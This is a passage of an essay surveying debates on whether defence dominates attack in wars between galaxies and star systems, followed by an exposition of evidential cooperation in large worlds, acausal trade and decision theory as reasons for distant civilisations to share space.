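| 5,000 km | 5.8 million km |
| 100 million km (10¹¹ m) | 290 km |
| 100 billion km (10¹⁴ m) | 290 m |
| 1 trillion km (10¹⁵ m) | 29 m |

The attacker would need an aperture about two thirds as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, tens of thousands of times wider than the essay suggests. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out the error but gives too large a figure, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which would focus the beam at least a thousand times more tightly than the target requires.

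A mature civilisation might be able to build an aperture of the right size, since a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would be about 116 million kilometres across. But the satellites would have to keep their light waves in step to within a fraction of a micron. They would also have to fill most of the aperture, because if they covered only a tenth of it, roughly nine tenths of the light would miss the central spot. Wiblin acknowledges that nobody can be sure such coordination is possible.

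Even poorly focused lasers could destroy a planet. If every aperture were only 5,000 kilometres wide, all the galaxy's lasers together could destroy Earth in about a quarter of an hour, provided the mirrors survived the power passing through them.

The best defence is to move. An attacker in Andromeda sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a habitat changes its velocity by 10 metres a second just after the light that the attacker will see has left it, it will be about a sixth of a light-year from where the attacker expects when the beam arrives. A laser with a 300-kilometre spot that could strike a thousand places a second would need nearly 900 million years to search the area where the habitat could be.

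Stars and planets cannot dodge like this, so Millidge advises a cautious civilisation not to depend on them. It would extract the hydrogen from its stars and distribute it among billions of habitats on irregular orbits, each with enough fuel for billions of years. Dispersal is already useful in Earth orbit, where Inkstick Media's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites favour the defender.

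Millidge also suggests sheltering important infrastructure behind a black hole. But according to the critique, a black hole bends passing light towards the region behind it, so an attacker might be able to use the black hole as a lens.

### Projectiles that can steer

To hit a moving habitat, an attacker needs a weapon that can find its target as it approaches. Relativistic kill vehicles are projectiles that travel at close to the speed of light and destroy things by hitting them. They could survey the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of flight, choose targets and steer towards them. Millidge thinks an attacker with a galaxy's resources could launch trillions at once.

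Because the projectiles are slower than light, the defender can see them coming. The defender gets *L*(1/*v* − 1) years of warning, the same formula as for an advancing frontier, except that *L* is now the distance in light-years at which the defender first sees the projectile.

| Distance at which the defender could first see it | Warning at 0.9 of light speed | Warning at 0.99 | Warning at 0.999 |
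|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years (launch from Andromeda) | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 50,000 light-years | 5,600 years | 500 years | 50 years |
| 1 light-hour | 400 seconds | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |

Millidge and Wiblin both use the slowest of these speeds, which favours the defender most. The attacker can also make the projectiles hard to detect by keeping them cold and dark and hiding the launches among its ordinary industry. But solid objects moving this fast between galaxies would be unusual, and sensors far outside the defender's galaxy could watch for them. Inside the galaxy, gas and dust would heat the projectiles, making them visible and limiting their speed, since they couldn't steer if their sensors melted. Defenders could also spread extra dust along the likely routes.

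Once defenders have found a projectile, they only have to make it miss, not destroy it. Space is almost empty, so it will then probably hit nothing. A laser could blind its sensors and vaporise material on one side, so that the escaping gas pushes it off course.

The critique doubts that this takes few resources. In its example, defenders deflect a million-tonne projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed, starting when it is a light-hour away. The critique gives them 4,000 seconds and estimates that making the projectile miss by 100 kilometres would take about 10²⁰ joules. Defenders at the target would have only 400 seconds, because the light showing the projectile a light-hour away takes an hour to reach them. They would therefore have to push at least ten times as hard. But even if this took a hundred times as much energy as the critique estimates, it would be only about a ten-thousandth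 of the 10²⁶ joules or so that the attacker put into the projectile.

The defender can also focus a laser more easily because its target is closer. A laser 100 kilometres wide can focus on a spot with a radius of 13 metres at a distance of one light-hour. To focus on a spot of a few hundred kilometres in another galaxy, the attacker needs a laser a million times as wide.

An attacker might still win by sending too many projectiles at once. Millidge describes waves timed to arrive with the laser strikes, in which each projectile splits into smaller ones that swerve at random. The attacker would aim first at the defender's sensors and lasers. A defender who saves energy on each deflection could still run out of working lasers, so the network would need a lot of spare capacity spread across many places.

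### Invaders that have to stop

Lasers and projectiles can destroy a civilisation but cannot take over its resources. To do that, an attacker has to land something, which must first slow down. A braking rocket would not be stealthy, because it points its exhaust towards its destination, and a large fleet might do this for thousands of years. According to the critique, a magnetic sail could brake without fuel. Millidge expects the drag on such a sail to give off visible radiation in all directions, so it would not be stealthy either.

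The surviving ships would arrive with little industry of their own, while the defenders would have had millions of years to develop their galaxy. Reinforcements would be millions of years away. Wiblin therefore thinks invasion would be useful only late in a war, after bombardment has badly weakened the defenders.

But an invader could use small probes. A probe carrying Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator could weigh only a few kilograms. Millidge imagines small probes slipping through gaps in the defender's sensor network and building from the wreckage of its infrastructure. If they grew undetected, they could fight from inside the galaxy, where their information would be at most thousands of years old rather than millions.

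The defenders would have to find each of these colonies before it became dangerous. That should be manageable in peacetime, when they can track nearly all the matter and energy use in the galaxy, but much harder under bombardment. If the smallest workable replicator weighs only 30 grams, claiming an empty galaxy takes few resources, but keeping intruders out of an occupied one is harder.

### Whether conquest could pay

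Suppose that a galaxy is worth *V* to an attacker, its owners spend *d* on defence, and the attacker must spend *k* times as much as they do to defeat them. Conquest pays only if

*kd* < *V*.

If *k* is 100, the defenders can make conquest unprofitable by spending slightly more than 1 per cent of *V*. This remains true even if the attacker owns a thousand galaxies, because it would still spend more on the conquest than it gained.

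According to the critique, the essay's conclusion is circular because it starts with two equal sides. The comparison partly answers this objection, since unequal resources alone do not make conquest worthwhile. Unequal technology might, because better weapons reduce *k*. The essay's conclusion is therefore strongest if civilisations have reached technological maturity before they meet. In a war, both sides would also destroy some of what the attacker wanted. Millidge and Wiblin both give the example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It would end up with more of them by leaving its neighbours alone and using the galaxies it already had.

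Nobody has calculated *k* for a whole war. Judging by the energy needed to deflect one projectile, it could be very large, but it would also depend on how many projectiles get through, how much damage they do and how many resources the sensor network needs.

Being ready for war also takes a lot of resources, even if war never comes. Large computers work fastest when their parts are close together, so scattering a civilisation among mobile habitats would slow its most powerful minds. The civilisation would also lose some energy and use fuel to keep changing orbits. It could not wait for signs of danger before dispersing, because a laser attack arrives without warning and a laser array looks much like ordinary equipment for transmitting power. Millidge also recommends hidden reserves for a counterattack. A civilisation with mature neighbours might have to maintain these defences for as long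 as those neighbours could reach it. An agreement that both sides trusted could free many of the resources they use for defence, which gives even secure owners a reason to negotiate.

If defence nevertheless takes far fewer resources than attack, galaxies should generally stay with whoever first develops them, as Wiblin concludes. Millidge expects fighting mainly in galaxies that two groups of settlers reach at about the same time. There would be few of these. In the earlier example of two civilisations that start simultaneously, 3 billion light-years apart, their probes would arrive within 10,000 years of each other in only about 40,000 of the more than 16 billion galaxies they settle in total.

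### When a settled galaxy could still fall

Young civilisations are the most obvious exception. One that still depends on planets, or on swarms around its stars, has most of what it values in predictable places, and a surprise attack could destroy it with few resources. But an attacker in Andromeda would react too late. It would see the first signs of industry 2.5 million years after they appeared, and its lasers would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, by which time the young civilisation should be mature. To succeed, the attacker would have to be much closer or attack inhabited planets before they showed any sign of industry. Life on Earth has been detectable for hundreds of millions of years, and Millidge takes our survival as some evidence that no powerful civilisation nearby does this. A civilisation that never dispersed would remain vulnerable however old it was.

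An attacker that hates what the defender is doing might also set out to destroy it without expecting to gain any territory. Millidge thinks such an attacker could keep up a bombardment indefinitely with a small share of its energy, even if it had no prospect of winning. A much larger civilisation would have an advantage because it could sustain losses for longer. Hanson allows for a similar possibility between stars, where a civilisation may have enough resources to ruin a settlement with long-range weapons even though it lacks enough to conquer one. Wiblin replies that an attacker with a specific complaint could probably get what it wanted using fewer resources by trading, and that a war visible across the universe might provoke others to intervene. Neither consideration would restrain a civilisation that valued destruction for its own sake and had no powerful neighbours.

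Attackers might also bypass the defences. Millidge leaves out espionage, cyberattacks and attempts to change the defender's beliefs, but suggests that cryptography favours defenders and assumes that a galaxy run by AI would be unified and good at correcting its own errors. A galaxy divided between factions would be less secure, since an outsider could offer one faction help against the others and send the offer at the speed of light using very little energy. New physics, such as wormholes or faster-than-light travel, could also remove the delays and long supply lines that protect the defender.

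### War at closer range

Defenders lose much of their advantage when the enemy is nearby. Between stars four light-years apart, an attacker's information is only eight years out of date when its laser strikes. In that time, the habitat from the intergalactic example would have moved only about 2.5 million kilometres, instead of a sixth of a light-year. A laser that struck a thousand places a second could search that area in about 20 hours instead of 900 million years, and it would need an aperture only about 150 kilometres wide. Habitats would have to move much faster or much more often to be safe. Millidge thinks defence still has a small advantage at this scale, provided the defender takes the same precautions.

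Gwern's *Colder Wars* reaches the opposite conclusion about wars between star systems. It argues that striking first would be almost irresistible, because an attacker could send a comet or a small moon at a planet from any direction, and breaking the object up would leave the same mass flying towards the planet. A comet as massive as Halley's, travelling at half the speed of light, would carry about 3 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Dyson swarm built from Mercury could supply in about eight hours.

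Deterrence might fail because the victim may not know whom to punish. Nuclear fallout contains clues to where a bomb came from, but one star system could steal a comet from a second and throw it at a third, which might then blame the second. It would be harder to hide who was behind a laser attack between galaxies, since a beam arrives from the direction of its source.

Gwern concedes that planets have advantages over attacking ships, including deep shelters, larger lasers and oceans that can absorb heat. Gwern does not settle whether these would stop a guided asteroid with its own lasers, but assumes they would not. The essay's pessimistic conclusion also depends on the victims living on planets. If they were spread among movable habitats, no single target would be worth hitting with a comet, but they would have to disperse before the attack.

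Factions within the Solar System are closer still. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm has a good chance of gaining a decisive lead, unless advanced AI has already given someone that lead. The swarm would provide far more energy than any source on Earth. But during construction, its collectors would be fragile, on predictable orbits, and only light-minutes from a rival's weapons. The builder may need to disarm its rivals or reach an agreement with them before it can finish safely. Distance would do little to protect the Solar System, though it would protect the galaxies the builder settled later.

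## How decisions can be linked without any contact

Civilisations that can never exchange signals cannot bargain, make threats or check whether anyone has kept a promise. But some theories of rational choice hold that an agent should treat its own decision as evidence about what similar agents decide. If those theories are right, these civilisations may still have a reason to cooperate.

### A dilemma played against a near-copy

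Suppose you play a game once against a near-copy of yourself who thinks as you do and differs only in trivial ways, such as having forgotten one childhood memory. You sit in separate rooms. Each of you can keep a dollar or give it up so that the other receives three. You each care only about your own money. The table shows what you would get.

| | Near-copy gives | Near-copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
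| You give | $3 | $0 |
| You keep | $4 | $1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by keeping the dollar, whatever the other does, but if both keep it, each ends up with less than if both had given it away.

Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best. Your choice has no effect on the near-copy. If the near-copy gives with probability *q*, you can expect 3*q* dollars from giving and 3*q* + 1 from keeping. Keeping is a dollar better for every value of *q*, so a causal decision theorist keeps. The near-copy reasons the same way, and you each leave with $1.

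Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the near-copy makes the same choice as you. If you give, you can expect 3*p* dollars. If you keep, you can expect *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, dollars. Giving is better if *p* is more than two thirds. If *p* is 90 per cent, giving brings $2.70 on average, against $1.30 for keeping.

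Causal decision theorists can accept all these figures, but they reply that someone who gave and received $3 would have had $4 by keeping, because nothing that person did could change the near-copy's choice. Caspar Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that experiments cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree only about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

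Supporters of functional decision theory, a newer view, regard a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may be running in several places. Two calculators of the same model don't influence each other, but they give the same answer to the same sum. Likewise, if you and an exact copy run the same procedure, you will either both give or both keep, so on this view you should compare $3 with $1 and give. The near-copy is harder, because nobody has worked out precisely when two similar procedures count as the same one.

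### Deciding as if you did not yet know

Now suppose that a reliable predictor tells each player what the other will do before either chooses. Your choice no longer gives you any evidence about the near-copy, so even an evidential decision theorist keeps the dollar, whichever prediction they hear. Both players therefore get $1. The information was useful to each of them separately, but both end up with less than if neither had heard a prediction.

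Updateless players avoid this by following the policy that would have looked best before the prediction. If both players have a policy of giving regardless of what they hear, each gets $3. Updateless players usually still use new information, because the best policy usually depends on it. For example, someone deciding in advance how to eat an apple would plan to throw it away if it tasted foul.

Updateless choice can also mean taking a loss. In a well-known example, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it thinks you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, an updateless agent still pays, though it knows it will get nothing back. Oesterheld accepts this, arguing that anyone who thought about such cases early enough would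 want to commit to paying.

### Hofstadter's letter

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the argument for cooperating with similar reasoners in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. He called the idea superrationality. In Oesterheld's simplified version, 20 people receive the same letter, which says that Hofstadter chose all of them for their rationality. Each can cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5.

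Each participant gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. A lone defector would get $43, but Hofstadter argued that rational people facing the same problem should expect to reach the same answer. He compared the participants to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. If reasoning leads one participant to cooperate, it should lead the others to cooperate too.

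One of them, Dennis, might try to improve on this with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other participants have no reason to follow that rule. Each has the same reason as Dennis to make an exception for themselves, so his attempt is evidence that they will all defect.

When Hofstadter ran a version of the game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Several who cooperated did so for unrelated reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to print that he had defected. Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma provide better evidence that people sometimes reason this way. Participants defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had defected and 84 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63 per cent when they did not know. One would expect this if some of them treated their own choice as evidence of the other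 player's, though psychologists usually attribute it to irrationality. Oesterheld doubts that such reasoning has much influence on everyday life.

### When a weak link is enough

Most agents are not near-copies of one another. Let Δ be the amount by which your cooperating raises the probability that each of *N* other agents cooperates, compared with your defecting. If each one's cooperation is worth *b* to you, and your own costs you *c*, you should cooperate if

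Δ*Nb* > *c*.

In Hofstadter's game, *N* is 19, *b* is $2 and *c* is $5, so cooperating is worthwhile if Δ is more than about 13 per cent.

With enough agents, a much weaker link is sufficient. Oesterheld considers a billion agents, each with a 1 per cent link to you. If you cooperate, you can expect ten million more of them to cooperate than if you defect. Cooperating is then worthwhile if each agent's cooperation benefits you by more than a ten-millionth of what you give up. The number of agents with no link to you makes no difference, even if they are 99.99 per cent of the total.

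If the links are largely independent, this is not a bet on a tiny chance of a huge reward. A 1 per cent effect on each of a billion independent decisions would almost certainly turn millions of them in your favour. But the 1 per cent could instead be the chance that a common factor links you to everyone, with a 99 per cent chance that you are linked to no one. The average gain would be the same, but you would probably gain nothing.

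Large numbers of cooperators also matter less than they seem to, because the cooperators have to divide their help among more recipients. Oesterheld imagines *n* perfectly linked agents, each of whom can help *k* others chosen at random. Each has a probability of *k*/*n* of helping you, so you can expect help from *k* of them, however large *n* is. If *k* is 1, cooperating is worthwhile whenever the help is worth more to the recipient than what the giver gives up. If the link were only 1 per cent, the help would have to be worth a hundred times what the giver gives up.

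If you care about what happens everywhere, you have to make a different comparison, because some of the agents linked to you will share your values. If you cooperate, that is evidence that they will too, and will give up something you want. Suppose there are 100 equally common sets of values, and each agent can either produce one unit of what it values or cooperate by producing three units divided equally among all 100. You gain 0.03 units when an agent with different values switches to cooperating, and lose 0.97 when an agent with your values does. There are 99 times as many agents with different values, so if you are linked equally strongly to both groups, you gain 2.97 units for every 0.97 you lose.

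In a large enough universe, the right choice in this example therefore depends on how the two links compare, even if both are very weak. Cooperating stops being worthwhile once your choice is about three times as strong as evidence about agents who share your values as it is about agents who don't. Agents with similar values might well think similarly, and nobody knows how to measure this.

### Cooperation across a very large universe

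People on Earth rarely need this argument, because they can usually talk, reward one another and punish cheats, and they often know enough about other people to predict them without treating their own choice as evidence. Oesterheld applies it to agents so far apart that nothing can pass between them. Researchers first called the proposal multiverse-wide superrationality and now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor did some of the research, but the topic is not a current priority for CLR, according to its *Overview*.

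The proposal requires a great many agents, most of them far outside the reachable universe. Several theories would provide them, and only one has to be true. In a common cosmological model, space is infinite. If conditions vary at random from region to region, there would then be infinitely many reasoners of even very rare kinds. The other theories include eternal inflation, in which new universes keep forming, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches.

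Agents that reason alike can have very different goals, because a decision theory is a method of pursuing goals. Oesterheld illustrates this with a donation game in which 20 sadists receive hours of torturing someone instead of money. If their decisions are closely linked, each gets more of what they want by cooperating, however terrible the result. Such differences in goals matter for cooperation because agents who already want the same things have little to trade.

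In a simple case, one agent wants only to reduce suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. Another wants art and lives in a world full of art and misery. The first could prevent one more unit of suffering or, with the same effort, create 100 units of art. The second could create one more unit of art or prevent 100 units of suffering. If each promotes what the other values, both get far more of what they want than if each pursues its own values. Neither has to know the other individually or find out what it did. In space, helping might include leaving some galaxies for other values.

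The agent you help also doesn't have to be the one who helps you. Oesterheld describes a long line of people who can each give $5 to the next person or keep $2, without knowing where in the line they are. Nobody can repay the person before them, but anyone who gives has reason to think that person, who faces the same choice, has given too. Agents can safely decline to help those who don't reason this way at all, since declining is no evidence that any fellow cooperator will help less.

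### Agreeing on a compromise without speaking

Real agents would have many possible actions, and none of them would come labelled "cooperate". Oesterheld suggests that they should all pursue the same compromise between their values. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ measure how good an outcome is by each agent's values, the compromise has the form

*U* = *λ*₁*u*₁ + *λ*₂*u*₂ + ... + *λ*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where the weights *λ* show how much each set of values counts. This form follows from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. It applies if every agent, and the compromise itself, meets the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and if the compromise always rates one option at least as highly as another when everyone else does.

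Agents can then act separately if each one judges the whole by adding up the value of what happens in each place. If someone wants as much total happiness as possible, an agent elsewhere can contribute without knowing what anyone else is doing. Someone who wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist is harder to help, because a second proof would be worthless to them.

Linked agents can all end up worse off if each gives its own values extra weight, as it might be tempted to do. Suppose two agents count their own values double, and each can produce either 10 units of value for itself or 15 for the other. Each will choose the 10, but with equal weights both would have received 15. Equal weights need a common scale, however, and there is no obvious one. Multiplying all of one agent's values by 100 would not change its own choices, but those values would count 100 times as much when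 the two agents' values are added together. Oesterheld aims for weights that give every cooperator the same gain, which still requires some way of comparing gains between agents.

Such a compromise can benefit only values that extend to events far away, which excludes a concern only for one's own experiences or home planet. People often want different things for distant events than for nearby ones. Someone may want cannabis to be legal, for example, but dislike their own daughter smoking it. A distant cooperator should consider only what that person wants for strangers.

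Cooperation also requires that both sides have something to gain. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each in a separate universe with 100 tons of steel. If both are equally good at making either product, every ton that one uses for the other's product leaves a ton less for its own. Cooperation would help only if, say, the queen's steel were better suited to staples. A superintelligence with a single simple goal might therefore have much less to gain from a compromise than one with many goals.

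### Trading with someone you can only predict

In acausal trade, agents with no contact also cooperate, but they do it by modelling each other. Each agent predicts what the other will do and makes its own action conditional on that prediction, as in "I will give you something if you would give me something in return". This resembles an ordinary exchange, except that predictions take the place of messages.

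The two agents don't have to reason alike, but each has to predict the other accurately. This can lead to an endless loop. To predict you, I have to know how you will respond to your prediction of me, which depends on my prediction of you, and so on. Barasz and colleagues (2014) showed that computer programs that can read each other's code can sometimes avoid this loop. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. A result in mathematical logic guarantees that two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate.

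Oesterheld treats superrationality as the special case of acausal trade in which agents already know that their decisions are linked. They don't need detailed models of each other, which makes superrationality much easier for people to use. Writers usually discuss the general case only for superintelligences, which might be able to work out how a particular distant mind would respond.

### Rejecting evidential decision theory

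Many philosophers think an agent should ignore anything its choice cannot affect. A standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of philosophers would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

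A common argument against evidential decision theory is that it seems to give bad medical advice. In an example by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a gene makes people chew gum and gives them throat abscesses, but chewing gum offers some protection against the abscesses.

| | Deaths among people with the gene | Deaths among people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Don't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

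Everyone is safer if they chew gum, but chewing is also evidence of having the harmful gene, so an evidential decision theorist might avoid it.

Oesterheld gives two replies. The first is that the link in this example comes from a gene that influences the choice, while the link between near-copies comes from their using the same reasoning. Functional decision theorists count only links from shared reasoning, so they can chew the gum and still cooperate with a near-copy. The second is that evidential decision theorists may be able to chew the gum too. The gene presumably works by causing a craving, which people can notice before they decide. If they then chew because they have read the study, their decision is no further evidence of the gene, just as a wet lawn is little evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler was on.

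Causal decision theorists can also endorse some cooperation of this kind. If you knew that someone would copy you tonight and make you play against the copies tomorrow, you could commit now to cooperating, which would cause the copies to cooperate. But this method cannot link you to a distant alien whose reasoning did not develop from yours. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, it could link you to future versions of yourself in other branches, which is a much narrower group.

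Someone unsure which decision theory is right might cooperate anyway, because far more is at stake if decisions are linked across the universe. This argument is reasonable if they think evidential or functional decision theory has a fair chance of being correct. But if they put that chance at one in a billion, they would be betting on a tiny chance of a huge reward, and most people distrust such bets.

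### When knowledge breaks the link

The reply about the craving creates a problem for cooperation. If chewing gum is no longer evidence once you notice the craving, cooperating might no longer be evidence once you understand your own reasoning. An agent that already knew its reasoning led to cooperation would learn nothing more about others by cooperating, and might then be tempted to defect.

One answer is that the agent's evidence about others is the conclusion it reaches, which it doesn't have until it finishes reasoning. If it then used that conclusion as a reason to defect, it would really have concluded that it should defect, and others who think alike probably would too. This answer works well for agents who cannot foresee their own decisions. It is less convincing for a superintelligence that can predict distant reasoners directly, because it would already have better evidence about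 them than its own choice could provide.

The line of people shows how harmful knowledge can be. If they know their positions, the first person keeps the $2 because there is nobody to receive money from. The second can work this out and does the same, and so on down the line. They would all give if they had adopted an updateless policy before learning their positions. Oesterheld recommends such policies for this reason, but they protect only against knowledge that an agent gains after adopting them.

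The link may also cover fewer agents than it seems to. If you cooperate because of an argument about linked decisions, your cooperation is no evidence about agents who have never considered the argument or who reject it. A sceptic could go further and say that only very close copies are linked, and they would share your values anyway. Oesterheld replies that decision theories are compatible with many kinds of minds and goals, so agents with different values should sometimes be linked. But he acknowledges that nobody has a general method for working out which decisions are linked or how strongly. This is the most serious gap in the proposal, which needs such a method to compare agents who share your values with agents who don't.

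Some agents might be negatively linked to you, meaning they are less likely to cooperate if you do. But a large group cannot be strongly negatively linked overall, because two agents who always do the opposite of a third must agree with each other. Oesterheld shows that if each of *n* agents either cooperates or defects, the average covariance between their choices (how much they vary together) cannot be below −1/(4(*n* − 1)). For a million agents, that is about −0.00000025, while the highest possible average is 0.25.

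### Guessing what distant agents want

An agent can promote distant agents' values only if it has some idea what those values are. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future missing one seemingly small part of them could be almost worthless. A mind that understood everything about human values except boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever. If alien values are just as fragile, attempts to promote them could easily fail.

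Oesterheld thinks this overstates the problem. A world of repetitive happiness may be dull, but it is much better than one full of suffering. A cooperator also doesn't have to satisfy any particular species. If the values of evolved beings lie close together, a cooperator that slightly misses one species' values will probably help another species with similar values, though it may help nobody if those values form small, scattered clusters.

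Studies of how evolution and culture shape values could offer some clues, though all the evidence so far comes from one planet. People could also leave the details to later AI systems that understand the subject better. Some might prefer to promote their own values because those are the only ones they know anyone holds, but they don't know how common those values are in the universe either. People on Earth already disagree widely, so nobody has much reason to think their own values are the usual ones.

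### Depending on an enormous universe

If the universe contains only a few civilisations, weak links between their decisions will not add up to much. Oesterheld argues that it can make sense to act as if the universe is large even without being sure, because a decision matters more if many others make it too. For the same reason, an agent concerned with total welfare should act as though it has many rivals. In both cases, an agent that cares about average welfare might have reason to do the opposite.

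If an infinite universe already contains infinite happiness, adding more leaves the total unchanged, so cooperating and defecting appear equally good. The same problem affects ordinary attempts to increase happiness. Oesterheld expects that a satisfactory method of comparing infinite outcomes would preserve most conclusions that hold for finite ones, but philosophers have not yet agreed on such a method. Some philosophers also believe that every logically possible world exists. If so, every possible event happens somewhere, whatever anyone decides, and no choice seems better than any other.

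## Whether linked decisions give a reason to give up space

Suppose two civilisations each want as many galaxies as possible, and every galaxy is worth the same to both. If one hands a galaxy to the other, the recipient gains what the giver loses. Even if their decisions are linked, so that each gives up a galaxy because the other does, both finish where they began. If some gifts go unreturned, each can expect to lose. They are in the same position as Oesterheld's queen and king, who had nothing to gain from making each other's products out of identical steel.

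Exchanging territory is worthwhile only if a galaxy is worth more to the recipient than to the giver, or if the exchange prevents a loss. Diminishing returns could create that difference in value. A civilisation that mainly wants to survive, or to understand nature, may get most of what it wants from its first thousand galaxies and very little from the next million. It could give up a lot of territory and lose little, while a civilisation with almost nothing would gain a great deal.

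The two sides might also want different things from the same galaxy. One might want to carve monuments from the rock of planets, and the other to burn the hydrogen in stars. If they divided the galaxies equally and kept each other out, each would get half of what it wanted. If they shared every galaxy instead, one would get all the rock and the other nearly all the hydrogen.

Sharing could also prevent a race or a war, but civilisations that begin billions of light-years apart may already have wasted resources on racing by the time they meet.

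Finally, a civilisation may care to some extent whether others get what they want, in which case a galaxy that goes to someone else is only a partial loss.

### An early civilisation and a late one

Suppose two civilisations will settle the same region. Each is equally likely to arrive first and get 90 per cent of the space, or to arrive second and get 10 per cent. They can each keep what they get, or both can follow a policy of dividing the region equally whoever arrives first. These numbers are only an illustration.

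If the value of territory to each civilisation is the square root of its share, four times as much space brings only twice as much value. An equal split is then worth √0.5, or 0.71, to each of them. Taking their luck is worth, on average,

(√0.9 + √0.1)/2 = 0.63.

Before they know who is early, both should therefore prefer the split. If value is proportional to territory, both policies are worth 0.5, so neither is better. But if racing would waste a tenth of everything and an agreed split would prevent that, a civilisation that didn't agree to split would get either 81 or 9 per cent of the original space. That averages 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from the split, so the split is better even for civilisations that value every galaxy equally.

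The faster returns diminish, the more an agreement is worth. The table leaves out racing and shows what guaranteed share would be as good as an even chance of getting either 90 or 10 per cent.

| How value grows with territory | Guaranteed share that is as good as the gamble |
|---|---|
| In proportion | 50% |
| As the square root | 40% |
| As the logarithm | 30% |

With square-root returns, the two civilisations could use up to a fifth of the region to make and keep their agreement and still do no worse than if they left the division to chance. They also don't need to divide the region equally to benefit. Moving from a 90–10 division to 80–20 gives them about half of the gain from an equal split, and moving to 70–30 gives them about four fifths.

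Diminishing returns give a reason to share only if they apply to each region separately. Suppose a civilisation wants as many happy lives as possible in a very large universe, where civilisations with the same values arrive early in some regions and late in others. Together they average half the space whether or not they agree to divide each region, so an agreement would only add the work of keeping it. The square-root example applies to a civilisation that cares mainly about its own region, or one that wants every region to contain at least some of what it values. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, would need one of the other gains as a reason to share.

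### After a civilisation learns that it is early

A civilisation that knows it is early values keeping 90 per cent of the space at 0.95 and an equal split at 0.71. The late civilisation would gain more from the split than the early one would lose, but it has nothing to offer the early one in return.

Causal decision theory recommends keeping the space. Evidential decision theory does too if the early civilisation cares only about its own region, because sharing can no longer be evidence that it will receive more there. Updateless choice can still recommend sharing if that policy looked best beforehand, just as it can recommend paying the predictor $100 after the coin has landed tails.

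Which policy looked best depends on what the other civilisation would have done if it had been early instead. The table shows each policy's average value to you before either side knows its position, assuming square-root returns.

| | Other would share if early | Other would keep if early |
|---|---|---|
| You would share if early | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| You would keep if early | 0.83 | 0.63 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Sharing is the better policy only if there is more than about an 81 per cent chance that the other civilisation follows the same policy as you, which is a lot to expect of two species from different planets. An early civilisation could instead share only with neighbours that would have shared with it. It might be able to identify them by studying its neighbours once they met, though every late civilisation would have a motive to appear willing to share.

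A real civilisation may have to choose a rule about sharing space before it knows whether the rule will help or hurt it. Fast expanders are hard to see coming, so when it launches its first probes, it may not know whether it is early compared with its neighbours. Evidential decision theory alone could then be enough to recommend giving the probes the rule. Updateless choice matters later, when colonists at the border learn that they are on the winning side and could ignore the rule.

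However, a superintelligence from Earth would know before adopting any policy that most stars outlast the Sun and that nobody seems to have settled the Milky Way. To share on the terms in the example, it would have to act as if it did not know these facts, even though it had known them from the start.

Some papers also question whether updateless agents do well in practice. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that updateless choice is exactly right for an agent that only wants the best expected result according to its initial beliefs. But it suggests that such agents may do worse on average in complicated environments, because they can get stuck with poor initial beliefs and fail to coordinate. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a partial remedy, in which agents who become aware of a possibility they had never considered revise their initial beliefs and then reconsider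 their plans. A civilisation that had committed to dividing the reachable universe could use this method if it discovered that cosmic acceleration would end.

According to *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, updateless policies are the best way to use coordination that already exists, but they don't create coordination between agents that have never thought about each other.

### What Finnveden concludes about aliens

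In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden asks what people should do differently if evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is sound. The conclusions, which Finnveden describes as speculative, are for people with "universe-wide values". If such people could affect enough of what happens beyond their reach, they would care about that far more than about anything nearby.

The most relevant one is that people should care more about whether AI systems from Earth benefit or harm alien civilisations, including those too distant for any contact. Finnveden's best guess is that linked decisions make work on this 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. The multiplier depends on how much someone already cares about alien values. Raising the weight they give those values from a third of the weight they give their own to a half multiplies it by 1.5, while raising it from a twentieth to a half multiplies it by ten.

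Finnveden would be surprised if a random alien civilisation's values deserved more than half the weight of your own, because your choice probably gives you more evidence about agents who share your values than about agents who don't.

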